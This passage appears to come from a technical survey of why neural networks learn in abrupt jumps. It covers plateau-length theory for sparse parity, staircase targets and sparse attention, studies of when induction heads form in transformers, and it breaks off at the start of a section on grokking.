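Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, predict when each jump happens as well as the order. Their procedure applies to two-layer networks with small starting weights:

1. Call neurons with near-zero weights dormant and the others active. For each dormant neuron, compute its utility, a measure of how well its output matches the error that the active neurons leave.
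2. Let each dormant neuron turn towards directions of higher utility. It turns much faster than it grows.
3. Add up each neuron's utility over time. A neuron becomes active when its total reaches a threshold set by its starting size, and this is the moment of the jump.
4. Let the active neurons reduce the loss as far as they can, recompute the remaining error, and return to step 1.

If a neuron's contribution is a product of two factors, the threshold is ln(1/s), where s is its starting size. With three factors, it is 1/s − 1. At s = 0.01, the thresholds are 4.6 and 99, the same as for half-learning in the two- and three-layer linear networks. In both cases, doubling the utility halves the wait.

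For one very simple linear network, Kunin and colleagues proved that the procedure's sequence of jumps matches that of gradient descent as the starting weights shrink to zero. They also found that the procedure closely matched simulations of ordinary two-layer linear networks, a simplified attention model and a network that learns modular addition.

The addition network worked with the numbers 0 to 19 and trained on every possible sum, so grokking could not occur. Kunin and colleagues encoded each number as a mixture of three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves in that order. Other things being equal, their lower limit on the time before a wave is learned is proportional to the inverse cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the limit eight times as long. In the usual set-up, where each number is an arbitrary symbol, all waves are equally strong,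 so the order in which the network learns them depends on the starting weights.

### Predicted and observed times in 200 worlds

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) tested predicted emergence times on a much larger scale. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author at the University of Manchester, who used AI tools for the theory, the code and the text. The networks learned facts about items on grids, such as "B is one step along from A" and "C is one step up from B". They stored each item as a position and each relation as a displacement. A diagonal step equals one step along plus one step up, but the networks had to discover this law from the facts. Training included about a quarter of the diagonal facts, and the test was to complete the rest.

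Each simulated world held 16 such laws, on grids of slightly different shapes and with facts repeated between one and eight times per epoch (one pass through the training data). Rydel's theory uses the list of facts to calculate how strongly they constrain each combination of positions and displacements. In a one-layer model, the error in each combination shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to that strength, so the model learns a law late if the law depends on weakly constrained combinations. For two- and three-layer models, where the combinations interact, Rydel solved the averaged training equations numerically.

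A law counted as emerged once the network completed all its held-out facts, with small errors in position, in ten consecutive tests. The tests came every 25 epochs. With 200 worlds, that gave 3,200 emergence times at each depth:

| Layers | Median emergence, fastest to slowest law (epochs) | Predictions within 25 epochs | R² of log times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 to 21,438 | 100.0% | 1.0000 |
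| 2 | 1,025 to 2,062 | 99.9% | 0.9979 |
| 3 | 1,125 to 1,400 | 98.8% | 0.9793 |

The median error was zero epochs at every depth. (R² is the share of the variation in the times that the predictions account for.)

The predictions scored remarkably well, but each one began from the network's own starting weights and used the complete list of training facts. In effect, Rydel ran the training a second time with the random order of the facts averaged out. The close match shows that this order had very little influence on the timing. It does not show that anyone could forecast the times from a few summary figures, or with less computation than training the network takes. Rydel also chose the grids during exploratory work so that the laws would emerge at different times. In the one-layer model, each component of the error shrinks from the start. Accuracy still jumps, partly because the score gives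 credit only when the right item is the nearest one.

Another experiment covered plateaus that more training alone would not end. Rydel trained networks on facts that left the underlying law undetermined, then added a single fact that determined it. After 2,000 more epochs, one-layer networks given the extra fact completed 77% of held-out facts, and two- and three-layer networks completed 100%. Copies that continued training without it completed between 3% and 11%. The median error in the predicted recovery time was at most 10 epochs. In a different experiment, one added fact joined two separate grids, and the networks went from answering at most about one in 80 questions across the grids to answering nearly all of them. Most of these networks temporarily lost some of the facts they had already learned.

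### Large starting weights and unknown correlations

All the plateaus near zero depend on small starting weights. When the starting weights are large enough, a network can fit its data by changing each weight only slightly. Its output then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which is called the kernel regime. The error falls exponentially from the start. Zhang and colleagues note that the same architecture can learn in stages or smoothly depending only on the size of the starting weights. Kunin and colleagues concede that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps, but suggest that a smooth curve might consist of many small steps.

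A forecaster also needs to know the signal strengths before training begins. For a linear network, the forecaster can compute them from the data. Rawal and DeWeese give a similar method for a first escape, which is to average the product of input and target over the training examples. Later jumps are harder to forecast because the relevant strength is the correlation between the remaining error and features the network has not yet built, so Kunin and colleagues must recompute it after every jump. For a language model, nobody has a list of those features in advance.

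The same feedback between factors occurs in the plateau before attention heads form, where the factors belong to different parts of a head or to different heads. Some targets are not correlated with any single input. Γ is then zero, Rawal and DeWeese's formula no longer applies, and the length of the plateau depends on how many inputs the network must combine before it gets any signal.

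## How many parts must be found together

Sparse parity is the standard example of a target that no single input bit helps predict. Each input is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network receives the strings and their answers, but not the positions of the k relevant bits. If the relevant bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the answer is −1 when exactly one or all three of them are −1, and +1 otherwise.

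A network that uses x₁ and x₂ but ignores x₃ is right half the time, no better than guessing, because x₃ is −1 in half of all examples and reverses the answer in each of those. The product of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the answer, however many of the right bits the set contains. Using two of the three bits therefore brings no improvement that training could build on.

With n = 50 there are 19,600 possible triples and 230,300 possible sets of four. Telling them apart takes little data, because each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. Usually 20 examples are enough to single out the right triple, and about 24 are enough for a set of four. The difficulty is the computation, since checking candidates one by one takes about 12 times as many checks when k rises from 3 to 4.

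Gaussian elimination can learn a parity much faster than gradient descent, from roughly n examples, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2. Gradient descent works with averages over examples, and any method that relies on noisy averages needs on the order of n^k examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) cautions that this bound doesn't strictly apply to ordinary gradient descent, whose noise comes from the data rather than from an adversary. Other researchers have built a highly artificial network in which gradient descent learns parities efficiently.

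### Hidden progress

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 ordinary network designs, from single neurons to networks 1,000 units wide, on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. Each step used a fresh batch of 1 to 1,024 examples. With the best of four learning rates, every design solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs. A transformer also succeeded, but it needed the Adam optimizer and batches of at least 16.

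In almost all the designs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. The number of steps grew as n^(αk) (often written n^O(k)), where α is a small constant that depended on the design. It grew faster than this on longer strings, so extrapolating the fitted curve to large n is unsafe.

The network does not seem to find the right set of bits by random search. If it did, about one run in ten would finish within a tenth of the average time, but Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and found none that finished much sooner than the median. When they restarted training from the same initial weights with different examples, the finishing times were close together, so the initial weights accounted for most of the variation. A million neurons searching independently should also succeed far sooner than ten, but extra width didn't help much, and the finishing time levelled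 off in tests with widths of up to three million.

The network can make steady progress because the gradient contains a very weak signal about which bits matter. Suppose each bit is +1 or −1, the answer is the product of four bits out of 51, and one neuron adds up all 51 with equal weights and switches on when the sum is positive. Apart from its sign, the gradient for the weight on a given bit is the average of the answer times that bit, with examples counted as zero when the neuron is off. If the bit is one of the four, it cancels and leaves a product of three bits. Otherwise, the result is a product of five. Whether the neuron is on correlates slightly with both products, but more with the product of three. The gradient's size is about 0.00115 for a relevant bit and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one.

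On a single example, the quantity being averaged is −1, 0 or +1, so the noise is at first much larger than the signal. But the summed signal grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the noise grows only as the square root of that number. If the gradient stays as it was at the start, the signal for a relevant bit adds up to about 11 after 10,000 examples, and the noise to about 70. After four million, they are about 4,600 and 1,400. Since the signal per example shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), the number of examples needed to detect it grows as n^(k−1).

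Barak and colleagues saw this accumulation in the weights on the relevant bits, which grew throughout the plateau. The loss fell only once these weights exceeded all the others. Someone who doesn't know which bits are relevant can instead track the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. During the plateau this distance was clearly larger than random drift would produce, though Barak and colleagues did not use it to predict when a jump would happen.

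The proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. For ordinary two-layer networks, the proof requires a special initialization and batches of order n^k, but in the experiments even single-example batches worked. The plateau did not appear in very wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power, where the error fell from the start.

### The information exponent

In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020), Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath worked out how long such a wait lasts when the target depends on one hidden direction in d-dimensional space. The learner adjusts a vector of length one by online gradient descent, which uses each example once. Let m be the vector's alignment with the hidden direction, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The average loss depends only on m, and the information exponent p is the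 order of that loss's first non-zero derivative at m = 0.

Near zero, the loss falls like m^p, so the pull towards the hidden direction is proportional to m^(p−1). A random vector in 10,000 dimensions has an alignment of about 0.01, which gives the following values:

| Information exponent | Relative pull at the start | Examples needed to leave the plateau (order) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | d |
| 2 | 0.01 | d log d |
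| 3 | 0.0001 | d² |
| 4 | 0.000001 | d³ |

For p ≥ 3, the amount of training needed scales as d^(p−1), up to logarithmic factors. This exceeds d because the weak gradient signal lengthens the wait by a factor of d^((p−2)/2), and the noise forces the learning rate down by the same factor. The length of plateaus in linear networks similarly changes from a logarithm to a power when the number of layers increases from two to three.

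Once the alignment is clearly above zero, the rest of the learning needs on the order of d examples. Ignoring constants, for d = 10,000 and p = 3, the plateau lasts 100 million examples and the drop lasts 10,000. Ben Arous and colleagues assumed that the vector keeps its length and that the average loss falls steadily as m goes from 0 to 1. Barzilai and Shamir removed the restriction on length and proved that unmodified gradient descent needs at least the same order of examples in a broad class of networks, provided that rare, extreme gradients don't dominate the updates.

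### Leaps and staircases

The information exponent describes only the first plateau. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines a measure for the whole training run, called the leap of the target. The target is written as a sum of products of inputs, and the products are added one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds, using the order that makes this number as small as possible.

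The product x₁x₂x₃ by itself has a leap of 3. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product but has a leap of 1, because each term adds only one new input. Such targets are called staircases. When x₁ = 1, the staircase equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which averages 2 if x₂ = 1 and 0 if x₂ = −1. So once the network has learned x₁, the effect of x₂ is visible, and once it has learned x₂, so is the effect of x₃. The single product equals x₂x₃ when x₁ = 1, which averages 0 whatever the value of x₂.

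According to Abbe and colleagues, online gradient descent takes on the order of d^max(leap−1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors:

| Target | Leap | Steps (order) | For d = 100, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The formula implies that doubling d roughly quadruples the wait for x₁x₂x₃, but it doesn't give the number of steps for a given d, such as d = 50.

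This general estimate of training time is a conjecture about fully connected networks, with inputs that are independent random bits or Gaussian numbers and targets that depend on a small, fixed number of those inputs. It excludes rare choices of coefficients that make a target unusually hard to learn. Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower version, for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and targets in which each product contains the previous one. Their proof requires training the layers one after the other and keeping the weights within bounds.

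They did try ordinary training, with 100 input bits and a target made of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. Each product contained all the bits of the one before, so the products introduced 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits in turn. The loss fell in four drops with plateaus between them, and the successive drops took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts. This is the saddle-to-saddle pattern again, but here the length of each plateau depends on how many inputs the network must learn together rather than on the strength of a single correlation.

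### Reusing the same examples

All these requirements apply when the network trains on each example only once. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two steps on the same batch can be enough to find the hidden directions of many target functions of Gaussian inputs. The batch needs on the order of d examples, whatever the leap. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could lower the number of examples only to about d^(leap/2).

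For example, if the answer is y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along the hidden direction, the average of y times z is 3 − 3 = 0, so a single pass gets no first-order signal. The first step changes the network's output on each example by an amount that depends on that example's answer. A second step on the same examples therefore has a gradient that also includes averages involving powers of y, and the average of y³ times z is 324. In simulations with 5,000 dimensions and 15,000 examples, a network that reused its examples aligned with the hidden direction in two steps, while one trained on fresh batches learned nothing.

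Reuse doesn't help quickly when the target is symmetric, meaning that z and −z give the same answer, because the product of z and any power of y then averages to zero. The argument also fails for parity, where y is always +1 or −1, because y² is then always 1 and y³ equals y, so neither adds information.

Repeating examples nevertheless speeds up learning parity too. In the preprint *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the parity of 6 bits out of 20. Training took 1,500 steps with a fixed set of 16,384 examples. When every step used all 1,048,576 possible strings, training took more than 2,000 steps and about 100 times as much computation.

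Liu and colleagues trace the speed-up to chance imbalances in a small sample. Repeating the sample keeps pushing the weights in the same direction, so the output layer grows sooner, and its larger weights produce larger gradients in the first layer. They found a comparable speed-up when the small set had random labels, so the effect doesn't depend on information about the right bits. Adjusting the size of each layer's starting weights or its learning rate removed much of the difference. In this case reuse seems to correct an unfavourable set-up, and the network still has to find the six bits together.

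### Supplying the intermediate steps

A plateau can also be shorter when the relevant bits can be detected individually. In sparse parity, single bits are uncorrelated with the answer only when +1 and −1 are equally common. If each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time, the product x₂x₃ averages 0.25 instead of zero. The answer x₁x₂x₃ then averages 0.25 when x₁ = 1 and −0.25 when x₁ = −1, so x₁ can be detected without x₂ and x₃.

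Adding an easier task can also reduce how many parts must be found together. For a product of eight inputs alone, the conjectured training time is of order d⁷. Adding the product of the first four inputs to the target lowers the conjectured time to order d³, because the network then has to find only four new inputs at a time. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) reports a similar effect in tasks that apply several functions in a row. A transformer trained only on chains of four functions failed to learn them, but one trained on a mixture of chains of one, two and four functions succeeded.

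Written intermediate steps serve the same purpose. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) breaks a long parity into a chain of two-bit parities. When the training data include the intermediate results, the transformer learns the chain one step at a time. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) first trains a transformer with such steps written out, then removes them one by one, each time the loss falls below a threshold. By the end, the transformer's attention is concentrated on the 9 relevant bits out of 20, one of 167,960 possible sets of that size.

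### Parities and staircases in natural language

Barak and colleagues leave open whether natural language tasks contain searches like the one parity requires. Unlike uniform random bits, some words in text are far more common than others and neighbouring words are related, so a fragment of a pattern usually carries some information about what comes next.

Most parts of a circuit are useful on their own. In ordinary text, a previous-token head can improve predictions without an induction head. For example, "City" is more likely after "York" if the word before "York" is "New". Training can therefore produce the previous-token head first and then the induction head that builds on it, much as x₂ becomes detectable after x₁. The induction head can't form until the previous-token head has, so a sudden jump is still possible without a large leap.

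No one can yet calculate the leap of next-word prediction, because that would require writing the task as a sum of products of known inputs, so the available evidence is indirect. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, estimates from Pythia models that each further part of a circuit multiplies the wait by only about 1.3. This estimate depends on the assumption that the last parts must align together. By comparison, for parity with d = 50, each further bit is conjectured to multiply the training time by about 50.

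## When attention patterns and induction heads form

At the start of training, an attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the context, so each token in a 512-token context gets about 1/512 of it. If the right answer depends on only one of those tokens, that token barely affects the head's output, and the gradient provides only a weak signal about where the head should attend. Previous-token heads and induction heads both start this way, and both have to develop sparse attention, which puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens.

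### One relevant token among many

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how long this plateau lasts in a simplified model. The input is a list of T random vectors of d numbers each, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model has a learned score for each position, and a softmax turns these scores into shares of attention. The model averages the vectors using those shares, then multiplies the result by a learned weight matrix. It has to learn both to attend only to the last position and to apply the right matrix.

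The other positions are interchangeable, so two quantities are enough to describe training. The first, w, measures how far the matrix has moved towards the right one. It starts at 0 and ends near √d. The second, Δa, is the gap between the last position's score and everyone else's, and it also starts at 0. The last position's share of attention is α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa)), which is 1/T at the start. If training follows the average gradient in very small steps, then

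rate of change of w = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

rate of change of Δa = α(1 − α)[w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

In each equation, the first term comes from the relevant token. The second comes from all the other tokens and is small during the plateau. At the start, Δa doesn't change because both of its terms contain w. The matrix has to improve first, and it improves slowly because its signal is proportional to α. Once w has grown a little, attention begins to shift towards the last position. This shift strengthens the signal for w, and a larger w strengthens the signal for attention in turn, creating a feedback loop that ends the plateau.

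The two weights of a linear network reinforce each other in the same way, but they stay at zero if both start there. Here w gets a small push even at zero, so the length of the plateau depends on how thinly the attention is spread, not on the size of the starting weights.

The model learns either the matrix or the attention pattern quickly when the other is already in place. For example, let T = 512 and d = 64, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the model attends only to the last position from the start, the equations predict that the loss will fall by 80% in about 50 time units. If it starts with the right matrix, they predict that learning attention will take about 530. In simulations where the model has to learn both, it takes about 5,600.

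To get a formula for the wait, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the two equations with a linear approximation around the starting point. The time for the loss to fall by a fraction ε is then

t = (√d · T/2) ln(ε · √d · T)

They also considered what happens when the relevant token appears B times in the context. The model then starts with B times as much attention on it, so T/B replaces T. The table compares the formula, for ε = 0.8, with a power law that they fitted to simulations of the same model:

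| Set-up, with d = 64 | Formula | Fit to simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens, relevant one appears once | 16,600 | 5,600 |
| 1,024 tokens, relevant one appears once | 36,000 | 11,100 |
| 512 tokens, relevant one appears 4 times | 3,400 | 1,400 |

The proportions are roughly right, but the formula's times are 2.4 to 3.3 times too long. The linear approximation treats attention as growing in proportion to Δa, but it grows exponentially with Δa. Keeping the exponential and dropping only the terms that are small during the plateau gives Δa = w²/2, and both w and Δa diverge at time √(π/2) · √d · T, or about 1.25 √d · T. This gives 5,100 for the first row, close to the simulations. The logarithm also disappears, which agrees with the fitted exponents of 0.99 for T and 0.49 for d.

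### Repetition across examples, and real transformers

A token can also recur across the training set without recurring within any one context. Zucchet and colleagues modelled this by replacing the relevant vector, with probability p, by one fixed vector that stayed the same throughout training. The plateau then scales as

√d · T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

For d = 64, a p of 0.1 shortens the plateau by 17%, and a p of 0.5 cuts it to a quarter of its original length. The part of the matrix that handles the repeated vector gets more training and improves first. This improvement starts to shift attention to the right position, which speeds up learning in the rest of the matrix. The plateau is shorter even when the test data contain no repetition.

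The advantage is temporary. The model learns nothing about the other vectors from examples that use the repeated one, so in the long run it learns more slowly than it would from varied data. In more realistic networks, repetition also risks overfitting.

Zucchet and colleagues next trained an ordinary transformer with two layers and four heads, using Adam. They put the relevant token at a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra input. The plateau still followed a power law, but the exponents changed to

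d^1.29 · (T/B)^0.80

Doubling the context now lengthens the plateau by 74%, compared with 100% in the simplified model. Doubling d lengthens it by 145%, compared with 41% before. Repeating the relevant token four times cuts the plateau to a third of its length, not a quarter. No power law fitted well for repetition across examples, but the jump still came earlier with more repetition.

The optimizer accounts for part of the change. In a transformer with a single head, the exponent of T was 1.07 with plain gradient descent and 0.57 with Adam, and Adam was nearly 100 times faster on the hardest versions of the task. The exponent also depends on the task. It fell to about 0.3 when the relevant token always sat at the same position, because the transformer could find the token by its position instead of by the mark. The theory therefore predicts which changes will lengthen a plateau, but researchers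 still have to measure the exponents for each set-up.

Zucchet and colleagues don't claim that sparse attention explains every sudden jump. Most jumps reported for large models appear in plots against total computation, which depends on both model size and length of training, so it is unclear which of the two causes them.

### Two sparse patterns at once

An induction head needs two such patterns, one in the previous-token head and one in the induction head itself. Zucchet and colleagues studied the pair with an associative recall task. The context lists pairs of symbols, such as K 3, M 8 and R 1, and ends with one of the first symbols, such as M. The right answer is 8. They dated emergence to the step at which accuracy reached 5%, and found that it scaled as

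(vocabulary size)^0.79 · (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary lengthens the wait by 73%, and doubling the number of pairs makes it almost five times as long. The exponent for the number of pairs is far higher than any they had found for a single pattern. They hypothesize that each attention layer contributes to it separately, because both have to pick out one token from a longer list. They did not test this directly, but they did observe only one jump, and the two layers' patterns formed at the same time.

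Repetition sped up recall as well. The jump came up to four times earlier when the queried symbol was repeated within the context, and up to twice as early when two particular symbols were queried more often than the rest. Too much of either led to solutions that failed on data without repetition. For example, if the queried symbol appears several times in the context, a model can do well by naming whichever value is most common. In some heavily repetitive runs, accuracy on unrepeated data began to rise only late in training, much as in grokking, although the training data still included rare unrepeated cases.

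### A law for induction heads in language models

Nobody designs ordinary text to require recall, and its repetitions are irregular. Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that would nevertheless give the emergence time of induction heads before training begins. They used 35 models: GPT-2-style ones with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, which they trained on a billion tokens of web text, and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. With B sequences in each batch and C tokens in each sequence, their fit is

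number of steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, this gives about 2,800 steps (2,900 with unrounded coefficients), or 46 million tokens. For B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the Pythia settings, it gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. The larger batches need a seventh of the steps but 18 times the tokens. This helps explain why earlier reports of when induction heads form range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

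This date is when the prefix-matching score starts to rise, which with small batches happens long before the model can reliably continue a repeated sequence. Olsson and colleagues placed the jump in their models at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, later than in either example, but they were tracking when in-context learning improved rather than when a single head first began to change.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of .986 between the predicted and observed number of tokens, but this overstates the law's accuracy. The number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size B and the context size C, which vary enormously between runs and enter both the predicted and observed counts. Even a rule that gave every run the same number of steps would correlate with the token counts. On a fairer test, predicting steps in runs left out of the fit, the law accounted for between 77%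 and 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps, which is still good for a formula with two inputs.

They also trained six of the settings with two more seeds each. The comparison below is only partly independent, because the law's fit already included the first seed of each setting:

| Batch size, context size | Steps by the law | Steps observed, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
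| 16, 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16, 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16, 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16, 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128, 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512, 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

In the worst case, the heads took over 50% longer to form than the law predicts. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 16%, so chance does not explain the gap. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the number of steps by 11%, while the law predicts 35%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 cut it by 16%, while the law predicts 40%. Larger batches and contexts seem to help less and less, which a single power law cannot express.

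Model size had no significant effect. The estimated exponent is −0.003, so close to zero that Aoyama and colleagues dropped size from the law. The evidence is weaker than the range of 50 million to 7 billion parameters suggests, because every model above 350 million is a Pythia model and all six have the same batch and context size. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from −0.13 to 0.125, so a model 100 times larger could form its heads in anywhere from 45% fewer steps to 78% more. Still, the result agrees with Olsson and colleagues, whose models of very different sizes went through the jump at about the same point.

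### Why longer contexts can help or hurt

Under the law, a longer context means fewer steps, but in the associative recall task it means many more, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also found a delay. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context has three effects in ordinary text. It adds tokens to each step, which makes the gradient less noisy, and it contains more repeated phrases to learn from, but it also adds wrong tokens that the head could attend to. The artificial tasks mostly isolate the third effect because their extra tokens add nothing useful.

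The first two effects should level off as contexts grow, so the third should come to dominate. Aoyama and colleagues saw a hint of this in runs with the batch size fixed at 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, where heads began to form later again at the longest contexts. They don't know whether this would happen in other settings. If it does, the law holds only for contexts below some length, and extending it to the far longer contexts of current models would predict that heads form earlier than they do.

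Part of the disagreement also comes from whether training is measured in steps or tokens. Under the law, doubling the context length makes induction heads form after 35% fewer steps but 30% more tokens.

Models whose induction heads form earlier can still finish with a higher loss. In training runs on one billion tokens with a context length of 1,024, larger batches made the heads form in fewer steps, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. With the number of tokens fixed, very large batches leave fewer steps for learning everything else.

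### How much repetition induction heads need

Induction heads did not form with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Texts this short rarely repeat a pair of tokens, so a head that continues repeated pairs would seldom help with prediction. To find out how much repetition is enough, Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence. In "the dog saw the cat and the dog barked loudly", three of the ten words repeat an earlier one ("the" twice and "dog" once), so the frequency is 0.3. Of those three, only the last "the" is followed by a word that had followed it before, so the reliability is one third.

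They generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, forced the second half of each 64-token sequence to have a chosen frequency and reliability, and trained 60 models on different combinations. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was approximately

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

The required reliability is about 0.89 when 1% of tokens are repeats, 0.37 at 10%, and 0.20 at 50%. These values mark the boundary where the predicted prefix-matching score is one half, so weaker heads can form somewhat below it.

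Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because a head that copies would be right nine times out of ten in the first case and only once in ten in the second. Copying in the second case therefore raises the loss unless the model gives the copied token only a low probability.

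The boundary doesn't apply directly to real text. In 64-token stretches of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the formula gives 0.30 as the reliability needed for heads to form, yet heads did form in models trained on this text with a 64-token context. This may be because their generated text spreads repetition evenly over all words, while real text concentrates it. A recurring name in a story is probably far more predictable than a recurring "the", and a head could learn from the names alone. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether spreading repetition evenly is a sensible way to imitate language.

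Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of 64-token passages that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the score rose more steeply but did not start to rise significantly earlier, contrary to what one would expect from the sparse-attention model. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no heads formed. The timing result can be reconciled with that of Zucchet and colleagues, who measured how long a model takes to reach a set level of performance. A steeper rise reaches any given level sooner even if it starts at the same time.

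Near the boundary, other properties of the data determined whether induction heads formed. Aoyama and colleagues built artificial languages with and without word categories, and with different distributions of word frequency. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the language that had both word categories and a few very common words alongside many rare ones, as natural languages do. With much more repetition, these properties no longer mattered.

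Earlier work described similar features as burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times in one context and not at all in others. Chan and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for sequences of labelled images, where burstiness made models more likely to read labels from the context instead of memorizing them. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced the effects of burstiness, a large number of items and uneven item frequencies in a minimal network built around attention layers, so these effects do not require a large model.

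### Three parts that wait for each other

The sparse-attention model couples one attention pattern to one matrix. A full induction circuit has more parts, and an experimenter can find out which of them cause the delay by giving the model some that are already formed. This is a stronger test than removing a head from a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing a head shows that the trained model needs it, but not that the skill developed because the head formed.

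In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a method they call clamping. At every training step, they overwrote chosen internal values with the ones a perfect component would produce, and let gradient descent train everything else. Their network was a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, which the network had to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them didn't help.

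Without clamping, the network soon learned to divide its guess between the two labels in the context, which gave it an accuracy of 50% and a loss of 0.69. It stayed there until the loss suddenly fell to almost nothing and accuracy rose to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues then kept only one head in the second layer and supplied parts of the circuit from the start:

| Supplied from the start | What the loss did |
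|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head's attention pattern | Plateau, then a similar drop |
| The whole previous-token head | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and the matching of query to key | A smooth exponential fall from the start |
| The copying of the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
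| The previous-token head and the copying | A nearly exponential fall |

The plateau disappeared only when a single part was left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that there are three parts, the previous-token head, the matching and the copying, and that each is easy to learn once the other two exist. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the first two and taken copying for granted. To illustrate this, Singh and colleagues trained a simple model whose output is a product of three learned vectors. Its learning curve had a plateau and a jump when all three vectors were free to change, and also when one was fixed at its final value, but it was smooth when two were fixed.

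The second row is surprising because researchers often track attention to the previous token as a sign that an induction head will form. Supplying that pattern alone did not remove the jump or change its shape much. A head that attends to the right token is of no use until it also writes information from that token in a form the next layer can read.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also found three parts, using a different method. In its simplified two-layer transformer, 19 numbers describe everything that training can change. Only three of them grew large, and they do the same three jobs: one makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the matching label, and the third sends that label to the output. When training could change only these three, the induction head still emerged, slightly earlier than when it could change all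 19.

Because the parts are separate, a change in the data can delay one without affecting the others. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of different characters, the jump came later. With the other parts clamped, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. Increasing the number of labels instead also delayed the jump, but this time copying was slower and matching was unaffected. They suggest that language models with larger vocabularies may form induction heads later for the same reason. The vocabulary exponent of 0.79 in the associative recall task is consistent with this, but Aoyama and colleagues kept the vocabulary fixed when they fitted their law, so the law doesn't include the effect of vocabulary size.

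The number of available heads affects the timing too. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with all eight second-layer heads active, several became induction heads, even though one would have been enough. Removing any one head after training reduced accuracy by at most about a percentage point. When they trained the network with only one of the eight, the jump came later, whichever head they kept. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form, and the strongest, in the full network. The other heads did not form in the order of how fast they learned alone. The second to form was among the slowest when trained alone. It may have formed early in the full network because the first head's output made its task easier.

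The separate parts formed much sooner than the whole circuit, so Singh and colleagues propose using short clamped runs to predict how a change in the data would shift the jump. This requires already knowing the circuit well enough to supply its finished parts, and they have tried it only on a two-layer network with a known solution.

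## Grokking and the length of its delay

The wait before grokking begins when the training loss is already close to zero, unlike the plateaus before networks learn parity and sparse attention. To explain the delay, we therefore need to know what still changes the weights and why the change takes so long.

### Memorizing and generalizing at different speeds

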